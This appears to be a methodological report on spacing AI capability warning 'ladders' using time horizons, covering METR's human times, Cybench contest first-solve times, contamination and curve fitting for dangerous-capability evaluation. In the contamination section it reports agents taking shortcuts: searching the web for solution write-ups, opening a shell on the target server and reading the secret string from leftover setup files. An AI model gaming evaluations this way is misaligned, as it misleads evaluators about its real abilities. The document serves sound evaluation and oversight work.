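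Kwa and colleagues had already conceded part of Witkin's case in the 2025 study. They wrote that their human times were noisy because the samples were small, that the times might also be skewed, and that the baseliners' skills varied significantly. In a capability ladder, the objection is strongest when an evaluator treats METR's hours as the time some other group would need, such as criminals or the staff of an AI company. It is weaker against the doubling time, because a constant timing error doesn't change it.

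### How timing errors affect a rung

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tests how much these problems matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in these times, including that from small samples, failed attempts and estimates, through to the horizons and doubling times. The pseudonymous author had AI write almost all the code, but has published it for others to check.

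The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, for instance because all the baseliners were fast, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

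These errors are a problem when an evaluator sets a rung at an absolute number of hours. For example, the AI Security Institute estimates 20 hours for "The Last Ones". If METR's human times are too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, a system with a true horizon of 20 hours could measure anywhere from 8.7 to 46 hours on METR's scale. At 4.2 months per doubling, the warning could come five months early or late. Whether METR counts failed attempts matters less, because the resulting change of 28–47% corresponds to about two months.

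The factor of 2.3 may understate the error because it reflects the differences among METR's own baseliners, who have similar backgrounds and are all new to the tasks. The contractors and maintainers in METR's comparison differed by far more.

Much of the error cancels if the same kind of people, under the same rules, provide the human times for both the rung and the tasks used to measure AI systems' horizons. Both are then off by the same factor, so the system still reaches the rung at the right moment. When the hours for the rung come from somewhere else, the evaluator should treat the rung as a range and begin the response when the system's horizon reaches the lower end.

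ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. Such a difference is a real possibility because Kwa and colleagues tried to match people to suitable tasks. If the people who did 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks, and the advantage grew steadily in between, METR would record the 16-hour tasks as 8-hour ones. It would count 8.9 doublings between the two lengths instead of 9.9, so the doubling time would look about 11% longer than it was.

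If the whole advantage arose between one hour and 16 hours, METR would count three doublings over that range instead of four, so the doubling time would look a third longer. An evaluator who relied on that figure would expect AI systems to reach the longer task lengths later than they actually would.

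## Taking times from hacking contests

Paying skilled people to attempt every task is slow and expensive. Hacking contests are a cheaper source of human times, because hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same challenges and the organisers often announce when the first team solves each one. Cybench uses these first-solve times as its human times.

### The 40 challenges as a ladder

Zhang and colleagues took 17 challenges from a HackTheBox contest, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from GlacierCTF and 2 from HKCert, a contest in Hong Kong. Sixteen of the 40 are about cryptography, and the rest cover websites, compiled programs, digital forensics and other areas. The longest first-solve time is 747 times the shortest, a range of 9.5 doublings. The rungs below are a factor of four apart, and each includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

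| First-solve time | Challenges | Solved by at least one model in 2024 | Successful attempts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 min | 6 | 5 | 18 of 48 |
| 8 to 32 min | 7 | 3 | 13 of 56 |
| 32 min to 2 h 8 min | 17 | 0 | 0 of 136 |
| 2 h 8 min to 8 h 32 min | 9 | 0 | 0 of 72 |
| 8 h 32 min to 34 h 8 min | 1 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues chose challenges whose times rise fairly smoothly on a logarithmic scale, but 17 of the 40 are on the middle rung and only one is on the top rung. That one, a cryptography challenge called "Robust CBC", took more than three times as long as the next longest. Evaluators therefore have only one challenge for testing AI on tasks longer than 8.5 hours.

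The results in the table come from eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024. Each model controlled a computer with standard hacking tools and had 15 steps per challenge, but could see only its last three steps. In these *unguided* runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 challenges. No model solved any challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that first-solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for AI agents. Between them, the eight models solved eight of the 11 shortest challenges and none of the other 29. Among the 11 shortest, though, first-solve time predicted difficulty poorly. All eight models solved a 9-minute cryptography challenge, but none solved a 4-minute forensics challenge or two other 9-minute challenges. Zhang and colleagues also write that most attempts at challenges of up to 11 minutes succeeded, but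 their results show 31 successes in 88 attempts.

They also ran the models in a *guided* mode, which splits each challenge into subtasks. One challenge, "MOTP", is a login page that asks for one-time passwords. Its subtasks are to identify the file that contains the account details, the file that contains the flaw, the operator that causes the flaw, the kind of value that gets past the login and, finally, the secret string. With this guidance, GPT-4o solved MOTP, whose first-solve time of 52 minutes is the longest of any challenge the eight models solved. Guidance raised GPT-4o's total from five challenges to seven, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from seven to six.

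Like the average number of steps in "The Last Ones", the share of subtasks a model answered correctly was a more sensitive measure than the number of challenges it solved. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges unguided but answered 47% of the subtasks correctly.

### From 2024 to saturation

Irregular, a company that runs its own security tests of AI models, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024, but by November 2025 the top score was 82%. It regards this as one of several signs of a shift in the models' hacking ability.

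Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), published a month before Irregular's figure, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of 35 Cybench challenges with a different agent. A low score may therefore show only that the evaluator used an unsuitable agent.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests. hugobowne's notes on the card, in *Section 3*, give single-attempt success rates on 35 of the 40 challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved 100%. The website AI World describes Opus 4.6's result as about 100% within 30 tries, which would be weaker.

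Cybench is now *saturated*, meaning the best systems solve even its hardest tasks, so it no longer gives an upper limit on their ability. The newsletter writer kenhuangus quotes Anthropic's description of Cybench as "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". Researchers still use it for other purposes. For example, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 of its challenges to compare security agents, taking their costs into account.

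Between the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and the Mythos Preview card, less than 22 months later, the longest first-solve time among challenges a model had solved unguided rose from 11 minutes to somewhere between 4 hours and 24 hours 54 minutes, depending on which five challenges Anthropic left out. That is 4.5 to 7.1 doublings, or one every three to five months.

This is a crude measure of how fast models improved. It probably understates the progress, because 11 minutes was the longest task any 2024 model solved, not a length at which models usually succeeded, and because the newest models solved even the longest tasks. But some of the progress came from better agents, since few evaluators today would limit a model to 15 steps.

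Total scores don't show whether models solved the longer challenges in order of length. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, provide some evidence. They estimated each task's *AI difficulty*, or how hard it is for AI systems, from which systems solved it. They then used METR's tasks to convert this difficulty into minutes and compared the results with Cybench's first-solve times. The two times were within a factor of two for 92% of the challenges.

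However, R² was only 0.45. Over Cybench's full range of 9.5 doublings, such small errors would normally give a much higher value, so the challenges Liu and colleagues compared were probably of similar length. They had excluded every challenge that no model solved, because they could not reliably estimate its difficulty for AI. Their result therefore supports first-solve time as a rough measure at the lengths models had already reached, but provides little evidence about longer challenges.

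### What the contest clock records

The time between a challenge's release and its first correct answer can include time not spent on that challenge. HackTheBox and GlacierCTF released all their challenges at the start, so if a team began with the easy ones, that time also counted toward its solve times for the hard ones. Three of the HackTheBox challenges have first-solve times of 2 h 0 min, 2 h 3 min and 2 h 12 min. The team that solved the third one first may have worked on it for about two hours, or for only nine minutes after solving the second.

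A contest also starts at the same moment everywhere, which is the middle of the night for some teams. If the team best able to solve a challenge is asleep, that time still counts. These delays make first-solve times too long as a measure of the work, but other features of contests make them too short. Several members of a team can work on a challenge together, and they have reason to hurry because the first team to solve it gets extra points or prizes.

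Some contests publish less complete records than others. HackTheBox did not publish first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues used the earliest time among the eight teams that solved every challenge. One of the other 4,485 teams may have been faster on a given one.

MOTP came from HKCert, whose organisers announced its first solves 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. They had released a second wave of challenges at the 4-hour mark but did not list which ones it contained. Zhang and colleagues assumed MOTP was in that wave because it was labelled "easy", and recorded its time as 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, its time would be 5.6 times as long, and GPT-4o's guided record would rise by 2.5 doublings.

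### The fastest of 5 teams and the fastest of 500

The largest bias probably comes from recording only the winner's time. Its size depends on how much solving times vary. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports times for people of different skill levels on the same contest challenges. On one challenge, beginners took 3 hours on average and experts took 37 minutes. The overall average was 1.78 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.76 hours.

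If times are log-normal and their standard deviation equals their mean, about two thirds of teams finish within a factor of 2.3 of the typical time. METR's baseliners differ by about the same factor. If a typical team needs 4 hours for a challenge, and a simulation draws each team's time at random from this distribution, the median winning time over many simulated contests would be as follows.

| Teams attempting the challenge | Winning time | Doublings below 4 hours |
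|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h | 0 |
| 5 | 1 h 34 min | 1.4 |
| 50 | 38 min | 2.6 |
| 500 | 20 min | 3.6 |
| 4,493, as in the HackTheBox contest | 12 min | 4.3 |

The winning time for the same challenge falls by a factor of 4.7 when 500 teams compete instead of 5, which is more than a whole rung on the Cybench ladder. The effect in a real contest is likely to be smaller, because many registered teams never attempt a given challenge and even the best team needs time to read and type.

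An evaluator could correct for this bias if it were the same for every challenge, but hard challenges probably attract fewer serious attempts. Suppose 500 teams attempt the 4-hour challenge and only 5 attempt one that takes a typical team 16 hours. The winning times would be about 20 minutes and 6 hours 15 minutes. The second challenge would look 19 times as long as the first (4.2 doublings), when it is really 4 times as long (two doublings). An evaluator who spaced rungs by first-solve time would expect AI systems to take about twice as long to progress from the first challenge to the second as they really would.

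An hour of first-solve time is therefore not equivalent to an hour on METR's measure. METR averages the times of people who complete the task alone, starting the clock when each person begins. No single factor converts one measure into the other, because a 20-minute first-solve time could come from a task that takes METR's baseliners several hours or from a 5-minute task that nobody opened for the first 15 minutes.

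First-solve times also leave out the people who fail. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people had eight hours for each set of contest challenges and could use AI chatbots from August 2025. The harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. If the threat is an attacker with ordinary technical skills, a winning team's time badly understates how much work an AI system would save that attacker.

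### Time horizons for hacking

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections. The tasks ranged from completing a single command, which takes an expert about a second, to Cybench's longest challenge. Only the 40 Cybench challenges had times from real contests. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the other 512 times, most of them with AI help, and used Cybench's first-solve times as reference points for the other contest challenges.

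Peters found that the 50% time horizon for hacking had doubled about every five months since 2019. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes, compared with about an hour in METR's study of software tasks. Some of this tenfold difference may be real, since a hacker often has to explore with little feedback and one wrong step can ruin an attack. Some may also come from the test's limits, since Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 actions.

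The first-solve times could explain much of the rest. A reader pointed out that they record the fastest team rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could be a significant cause of his low horizons. In the simulated example, a few hundred teams are enough to make a task look ten times shorter.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues points the other way. The times they predicted from METR's scale were close to the first-solve times, but should have been about ten times longer if first-solve times were a tenth of METR's times for equally hard tasks. However, they excluded the challenges that no model solved, which were the most likely to have long predicted times, and this could hide part of the difference. On short challenges, the time a team spends getting started may also cancel out the advantage of being the fastest.

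In a follow-up plan, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters asked for a security professional to help with the estimates. He then founded Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, he describes its study as based on work with ten security practitioners. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills.

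The 2026 Lyptus study kept the five collections and added two based on vulnerabilities in real software. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, which summarises a newsletter account of the study, also mentions a new set of 291 tasks with time estimates that the ten professionals had calibrated. The resulting scale still combines different kinds of human time, but it no longer relies on one software engineer's judgement for most of its range. Ten people could hardly have timed every task several times, so many of the times must still be estimates. The AI Security Institute also uses estimated expert times for its own hacking challenges.

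The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the results differ considerably from those of the first study.

| | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50% time horizon | 6 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Doubling time since 2019 | about 5 months | 9.8 months |
| Doubling time since 2024 | not given separately | 5.7 months |

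The jump from 6 minutes to 3 hours is 4.9 doublings, and AI progress accounts for only a small part of it. The best models in the two studies came out about eight months apart, which is enough time for 1.4 doublings at 5.7 months each. The other 3.5, a factor of about 11, presumably come from changes in the human times, the tasks and the amount of text each model could process. An evaluator who set a hacking rung at one hour on Peters's scale would have thought the best models were more than three doublings below it, but on the Lyptus scale, models only eight months newer were well past it.

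The two doubling times since 2019 also disagree, even though they cover mostly the same years. One reason may be how weak the earliest models were. Projecting Peters's trend back to November 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, gives a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the study. Such a model's position is largely extrapolated, but it strongly affects the slope of the trend line. The doubling time since 2024 is a better basis for spacing rungs, because the models it covers could solve tasks of the lengths that matter.

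### Solutions on the internet

After a contest, players often publish write-ups of how they solved each challenge. If a write-up is in an AI system's training data, the system may reproduce the solution instead of working it out, a problem called *contamination*. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit it by choosing contests from 2022 to 2024, and nearly all the successes in 2024 were on challenges published after the model's training data ended. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, after all four contests had published their challenges. Write-ups of all 40 challenges were probably available when later models were trained.

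Zhang and colleagues mention an example from another benchmark, built from New York University's student contests. A Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended. The 2023 challenges may have been harder, but the same pattern would appear if the model had memorized solutions to the 2022 challenges.

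Contamination could distort results most on the longest challenges, because a model can recall the answer to a 7-hour challenge as easily as to a 7-minute one. Success rates would then fall less steeply as human time increases, and systems would appear to solve the longest challenges earlier than they really could. Peters cites analyses in which contamination raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

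A model with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. Peters caught models searching the web for write-ups several times before he restricted their access. Zhang and colleagues allowed internet access and saw no such leaks, but their agent took other shortcuts. Once it opened a command line directly on the server it was supposed to break into, and another time it found the secret string in leftover setup files. They discovered both gaps by reading the records of each run, then closed them.

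Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 100% on Cybench, since Mythos Preview also completed "The Last Ones", which is not a public contest challenge. But we can't tell from Cybench scores alone how much of the rise came from skill.

Evaluators can avoid published solutions by testing AI systems in live contests or on flaws that nobody has made public. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) takes the second approach, using vulnerabilities whose discoverers confirmed that no solution was public. Such tasks have no first-solve times, so an evaluator who wants to rank them by how long they take people has to time or estimate them separately. A live contest provides new times, but unless the organisers ban AI tools, the winning team may have been fast because it used the same systems that the evaluator wants to test.

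## Checking that equal ratios of time are equal steps in difficulty

Tasks that take skilled people 4, 15, 60 and 240 minutes are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They are evenly spaced in difficulty only if every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Timing more people can't test this, so an evaluator has to compare the human times with AI systems' results on the same tasks.

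This comparison is possible because a task's difficulty for AI is measured by which systems solve it, not by how long it takes people. If nine out of ten systems solve one 10-minute task and only two out of ten solve another, the second is harder for AI, though both take people equally long.

### A curve instead of a straight line

Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from the version of METR's method in which all systems share one slope:

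log-odds of success = a − b log₂ t

This is the success curve from earlier, rewritten with the system's ability, a, in place of its horizon. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by b, whether the task grows from 2 seconds to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Because the formula assumes equal steps in difficulty, fitting it can't test that assumption.

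Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success = a − b f(log₂ t)

The curve could rise at any rate but never fall. All 26 systems shared it, so it describes how difficulty changes with task length for AI systems in general. METR had already tried a separate flexible curve for each system, but these predicted no better than the straight line.

A second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty for AI is the curve's value at its human time, plus one deviation shared by its family of similar tasks and one specific to that task.

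A system's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way, and this model also takes that into account. A system got the same result on every attempt for 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight identical results on one task are therefore much weaker evidence than eight results on different tasks, so the model gives them less weight.

A flexible curve nearly always fits existing data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested how well each model predicted results that had not been used to fit it. They used *cross-validation*, which meant sorting the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the models to four groups and predicting the fifth, then repeating this until they had predicted every group. They kept all the tasks in a family in the same group because a model could otherwise predict a task well just because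 it had been fitted to a near copy.

They scored the predictions in 12 ways, using four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12. All the scores use the same predictions, so they are not independent confirmations. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the curve comes from the 26 systems taken together.

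### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours both multiply the human time by ten, or 3.3 doublings, but the first is a much smaller step in difficulty.

Suppose one system has a 50% time horizon of 3 minutes and another has a horizon of 30 minutes. If every doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as in the earlier example, the second system completes 91% of 3-minute tasks, compared with 50% for the first. But if difficulty rises only as much between 3 and 30 minutes as it ordinarily does over half a doubling, the second system completes just 59%. It is then only slightly better than the first, although its horizon is still ten times as long.

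Using a curve instead of a straight line changed the estimates most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes on METR's scale, and moved some of them outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the curves give almost the same success rates. The flat stretch therefore matters little for measuring today's leading systems, but it matters a good deal for placing the lower rungs of a ladder.

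Errors in the human times can flatten a curve, because they mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length. But in its March note on modelling, METR found no clear sign that the spread in people's times changed with task length, so timing errors should have flattened other parts of the curve too.

The mix of tasks is a more likely cause. METR's note says the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. Tasks differ in subject and messiness as well as length, so the result depends strongly on which kinds are common at each length. If many of METR's 20-minute tasks are kinds that AI systems do well, the curve will be flat there, even if most 20-minute tasks outside METR's set are harder than 5-minute ones. An evaluator with different tasks should fit a new curve instead of copying this one.

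### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian name two requirements for such a scale. *Predictiveness* means that human time indicates how likely AI systems are to succeed. *Comparability* means that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty anywhere on the scale.

To check how well human time predicts success between two task lengths, an evaluator can compare a system whose horizon is the shorter length with one whose horizon is the longer length. If the two systems have similar success rates at both lengths, human time predicts little in that range, and the longer horizon is not evidence of a large gain in ability.

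Human time predicts AI success across METR's suite as a whole, but only weakly for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in that range isn't comparable with one elsewhere. Equal steps aren't enough to make a scale useful, however. If the curve of AI success against human time were almost flat along its whole length, the steps would be equal but wouldn't mean much.

A plot of successive AI systems' success rates on tasks of several fixed lengths, with one line per length, can show both properties. Wide gaps between the lines show that human time predicts success, and equal gaps show that the steps are comparable. In Nguyen and Fithian's plot, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly touch.

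They also suggest that human time should explain at least half of the variation in AI difficulty, as a minimum standard. METR's tasks meet this standard overall, but tasks of the same length differ considerably in how hard they are for AI. Researchers disagree about how this affects the horizons.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. On this view, METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, is roughly ten times too long for current systems. By contrast, the alternative curves in METR's March note mostly gave longer 80% horizons.

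A scale that meets both requirements can still mislead. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number is enough to describe a system's ability, and that human time means the same thing for every task. The last assumption is doubtful for any ladder that mixes first-solve times from contests with METR's averages.

### Why METR's trend survives

The flat stretch does not undermine METR's finding of steady exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each system a unitless ability score. When they shifted and stretched these scores to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The horizons in minutes from their own model matched METR's less closely.

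This happens because the methods convert ability to minutes differently. With a straight line, the logarithm of a system's horizon is its ability divided by the slope, so METR's plot shows ability on a different scale. With a curve, the evaluator finds the human time at which the curve reaches the system's level of ability. A flat stretch in the curve has little effect on the ability scores, which depend on results from the whole suite, but it has a large effect on the conversion because a small gain in ability can take a system from one end of the stretch to the other.

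The trend in METR's plot is therefore a good way to estimate how quickly systems are improving, but the plot's vertical axis is unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes. Evaluators should use the curve to decide which tasks systems can do.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the close match would not have held if the curve had been further from a straight line. Adding tasks to the suite could bend the curve, so METR's trend would then need the same check again.

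### Desktop work and video

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests AI agents on 108 ordinary computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

The OSWORLD team compared human time with the average partial score of five AI models. They called a task hard for agents if the average was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.7. The percentages they published fit only one set of task counts if all 108 tasks are included.

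| Time for a skilled person | Tasks | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 4 (44.4%) |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 35 (57.4%) |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 29 (76.3%) |

Tasks that take people longer are more often hard for agents, but the relationship is loose. Of the nine shortest tasks, only one was easy for agents and four were hard. Nine tasks are too few to say how common hard tasks are among short ones, since four out of nine would be an unsurprising result if the true share were anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

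The reasons for the failures are better evidence than the percentages. In one task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button used to be. Agents also struggle to check by eye whether they have edited a video correctly. These tasks are difficult for agents because they require timing and perception, which hardly affect how long a person takes.

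Such difficulties can also disappear quickly. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* noted that the best AI systems then solved a little over 40% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, which took people a median of 112 seconds. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that leading agents solve 79–83% of those tasks. A curve fitted to the older results would now overstate the difficulty of these short desktop tasks.

Human time predicts success better in *OSWORLD 2.0* when only complete success counts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, at most 10% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. If either model has a 50% time horizon on this work, it is below 45 minutes. On METR's tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, which is at least four doublings longer. A 2-hour desktop task and a 2-hour programming task are clearly not equally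 difficult for models.

In July 2025, METR researchers Kwa and Cheng repeated the horizon analysis on collections of tasks from other fields. According to METR's summary, horizons grew exponentially in those fields too, but their absolute lengths differed. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

If two subjects differ only by a constant factor, an evaluator can make a separate ladder for each and keep the same spacing. Separate ladders do not help when human time does not predict success within a subject. Nguyen and Fithian report that in METR's comparison, human time correlated only weakly with AI success on questions about videos, plausibly because a person has to watch a long video even to answer a simple question about it. A ladder of such questions, graded by human time, would mostly rank the videos by length.

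### Labour-market tasks

The largest test outside software covers office and professional work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) turned more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations into about 12,000 specific examples. They tested 41 language models, with five attempting each example. People with experience of the work said how long it took and rated the answers from 1 to 9. They rated 60% of answers 7 or higher, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits.

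Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, while the same researchers calculated a fall of 1.08 from METR's data. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, making the task ten times as long would reduce its success rate to 53% with the smaller fall and 34% with the larger.

A horizon is hard to interpret when the curve is this flat. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. With a slope of 0.27, this gain means that the task length at which they succeed 60% of the time grew 43-fold, or 5.4 doublings. With a slope of 1.08, it would have grown only 2.6-fold.

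Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months but prefer to measure progress by success rates, because even a tiny improvement produces a very short doubling time if the curve is flat enough. An evaluator who compared their doubling time with METR's would wrongly conclude that AI was improving much faster at office work than at programming.

The relationship also varied between occupations. The models' success fell measurably as tasks got longer in 11 of 22 groups of jobs, but not in the other 11. For some of those 11, the samples were too small to tell. The estimate for legal work, for example, is so uncertain that the true slope could be as steep as in computing. There is stronger evidence that task length made little difference for healthcare practitioners and technical staff, whose slope, based on over 5,000 ratings, was close to zero and fairly precise.

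Workers gave the times from memory or judgement, and errors in those times could have flattened the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. In METR's checks of estimated times, the median error was about a factor of two. Mertens and colleagues also recalculated METR's slope without the shortest tasks, and it stayed steep, at 0.99.

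The survey's design may explain more. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. If a report takes an employee two days because most of the facts are hard to find, giving the model those facts removes much of the work but leaves the human time at two days. Long tasks would then look easier than they are in practice. The study is strong evidence that human time predicts little for short written answers, but it is weaker evidence about long jobs that an AI agent has to carry out by itself.

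Flat curves are a particular problem for warnings. On METR's tasks, a system that fails most 8-hour tasks can still be reliable at 15-minute ones, so it is noticeable when a system starts to succeed at longer tasks. In the labour-market data, the models succeeded on many tasks of every length and improved at all lengths together, so no single length separates the tasks they can do from the ones they can't. An evaluator would learn more by tracking the success rate on a fixed set of dangerous tasks.

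### Reworking a ladder

To check a ladder, the evaluator runs AI systems of widely different ability on every task, including systems a few years old, because tasks that all the systems solve, or that none of them solve, can't be placed accurately. The evaluator then estimates how difficult each task is for AI from these results alone and plots that difficulty against the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tried this two-step version and found that it predicted almost as well as their full models.

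Each plot should cover one subject, because mixing subjects can create or hide a bend. If the points show no clear upward trend, the evaluator should rank those tasks by AI difficulty instead. If the points rise, the evaluator merges rungs where the curve is flat and adds rungs where it is steep.

We assume that the tasks on the ladder of 4, 15, 60 and 240 minutes follow the curve for METR's suite. We simplify that curve by treating difficulty as constant from 2 to 30 minutes and as rising by the same amount with each doubling of time outside that range.

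| Rung | Doublings of human time above the rung below | Steps in AI difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | – | – |
| 15 minutes | 1.9 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 240 minutes | 2 | 2 |

If AI systems improved steadily, they would pass the 4-minute and 15-minute rungs almost together, then take some time to reach 60 minutes and twice as long to get from there to 240. An evaluator who thought the rungs were evenly spaced would see this as a slowdown, and might relax just as systems approached the most dangerous rung.

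The evaluator can fix this by merging the two lowest rungs into one that covers 2 to 30 minutes and adding a rung at 120 minutes.

| New rung | Steps in AI difficulty above the rung below |
|---|---|
| 2 to 30 minutes | – |
| 60 minutes | 1 |
| 120 minutes | 1 |
| 240 minutes | 1 |

The new ladder still has four rungs and ends at the same task length, but the steps are now about equal. The lowest step is slightly larger than it appears in the table, because the real curve isn't completely flat and the merged rung includes some tasks much shorter than 30 minutes.

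The merged rung can use the tasks from both old ones, but the rung at 120 minutes needs new tasks, which may be scarce. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours. With so few, a handful of unusual tasks could produce a bend in the curve, so the evaluator should check that the bend remains when whole families of tasks are left out.

The curve also ends at the longest timed task. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond METR's maximum of about 30 hours should continue the same line. A 60-hour task could be slightly harder for AI than a 30-hour one, or much harder.

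METR has since added tasks in that range. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite, along with more open-ended work. In one of the open-ended tasks, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If the longest tasks are mainly work of this kind, the step up in difficulty to them could be much larger than one would expect from the human times.

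A plot may not show such a change at first. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model places unsolved tasks partly by their human time, so these tasks tend to appear close to the existing curve whatever their actual difficulty. Until some systems succeed on the longer tasks, the evaluator should treat the size of that step as unknown.

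## Turning a doubling time into a distance between rungs

An evaluator who tests AI systems once a quarter doesn't see their progress between tests, so the distance between rungs has to fit both how fast AI progresses and how often they test.

### Deriving the rule

The *assessment interval*, D, is the calendar time between rounds of tests. If the best system's time horizon doubles every T months, it rises by D/T doublings between rounds. With tests every three months and a doubling time of six months, that is half a doubling, so a horizon of 10 hours in one round becomes about 14 hours in the next.

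If neighbouring rungs are at least D/T doublings apart, the best system can pass at most one new rung between rounds. If they are closer together, it may pass two, and the developer then learns about both at once, when the response to the lower one is already overdue.

The last gap, between the highest warning rung and the dangerous task length, has to be wider. Suppose a system passes the warning rung the day after a round of tests. The evaluator won't find out for almost D months. The developer then needs another R months to respond, for instance by improving its security, and AI progress continues in the meantime. By the time the safeguards are ready, the horizon may have risen by (D + R)/T doublings. The last gap, in doublings, should therefore be:

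gap = (D + R)/T + J + E

J allows for systems that jump above the trend, and E allows for measurement error. R starts when the tests start, so it includes the time the evaluator needs to run them and interpret the results.

If D and R are both three months, the first term alone gives these gaps.

| Doubling time | Rise in six months | Danger as a multiple of the warning rung |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.9 doublings | 1.8 |
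| 4 months | 1.5 doublings | 2.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 doublings | 3.2 |
| 89 days | 2.1 doublings | 4.1 |

The rule assumes that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Where difficulty barely rises with human time, as Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a system could pass several correctly spaced rungs at once.

### A ladder for a danger at 40 hours

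Suppose an evaluator decides that a system becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. The evaluator allows one doubling for measurement error and, for now, none for jumps. With a doubling time of 7 months, the last gap is 1.9 doublings, which puts the warning rung at about 11 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap is 2.7 doublings, which puts it at about 6 hours.

The evaluator can then add lower rungs, each D/T doublings below the one above.

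| Rung | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 40 h | 40 h |
| Last warning | 11 h | 6.3 h |
| Next rung down | 8.2 h | 3.5 h |
| Next rung down | 6.1 h | 2.0 h |

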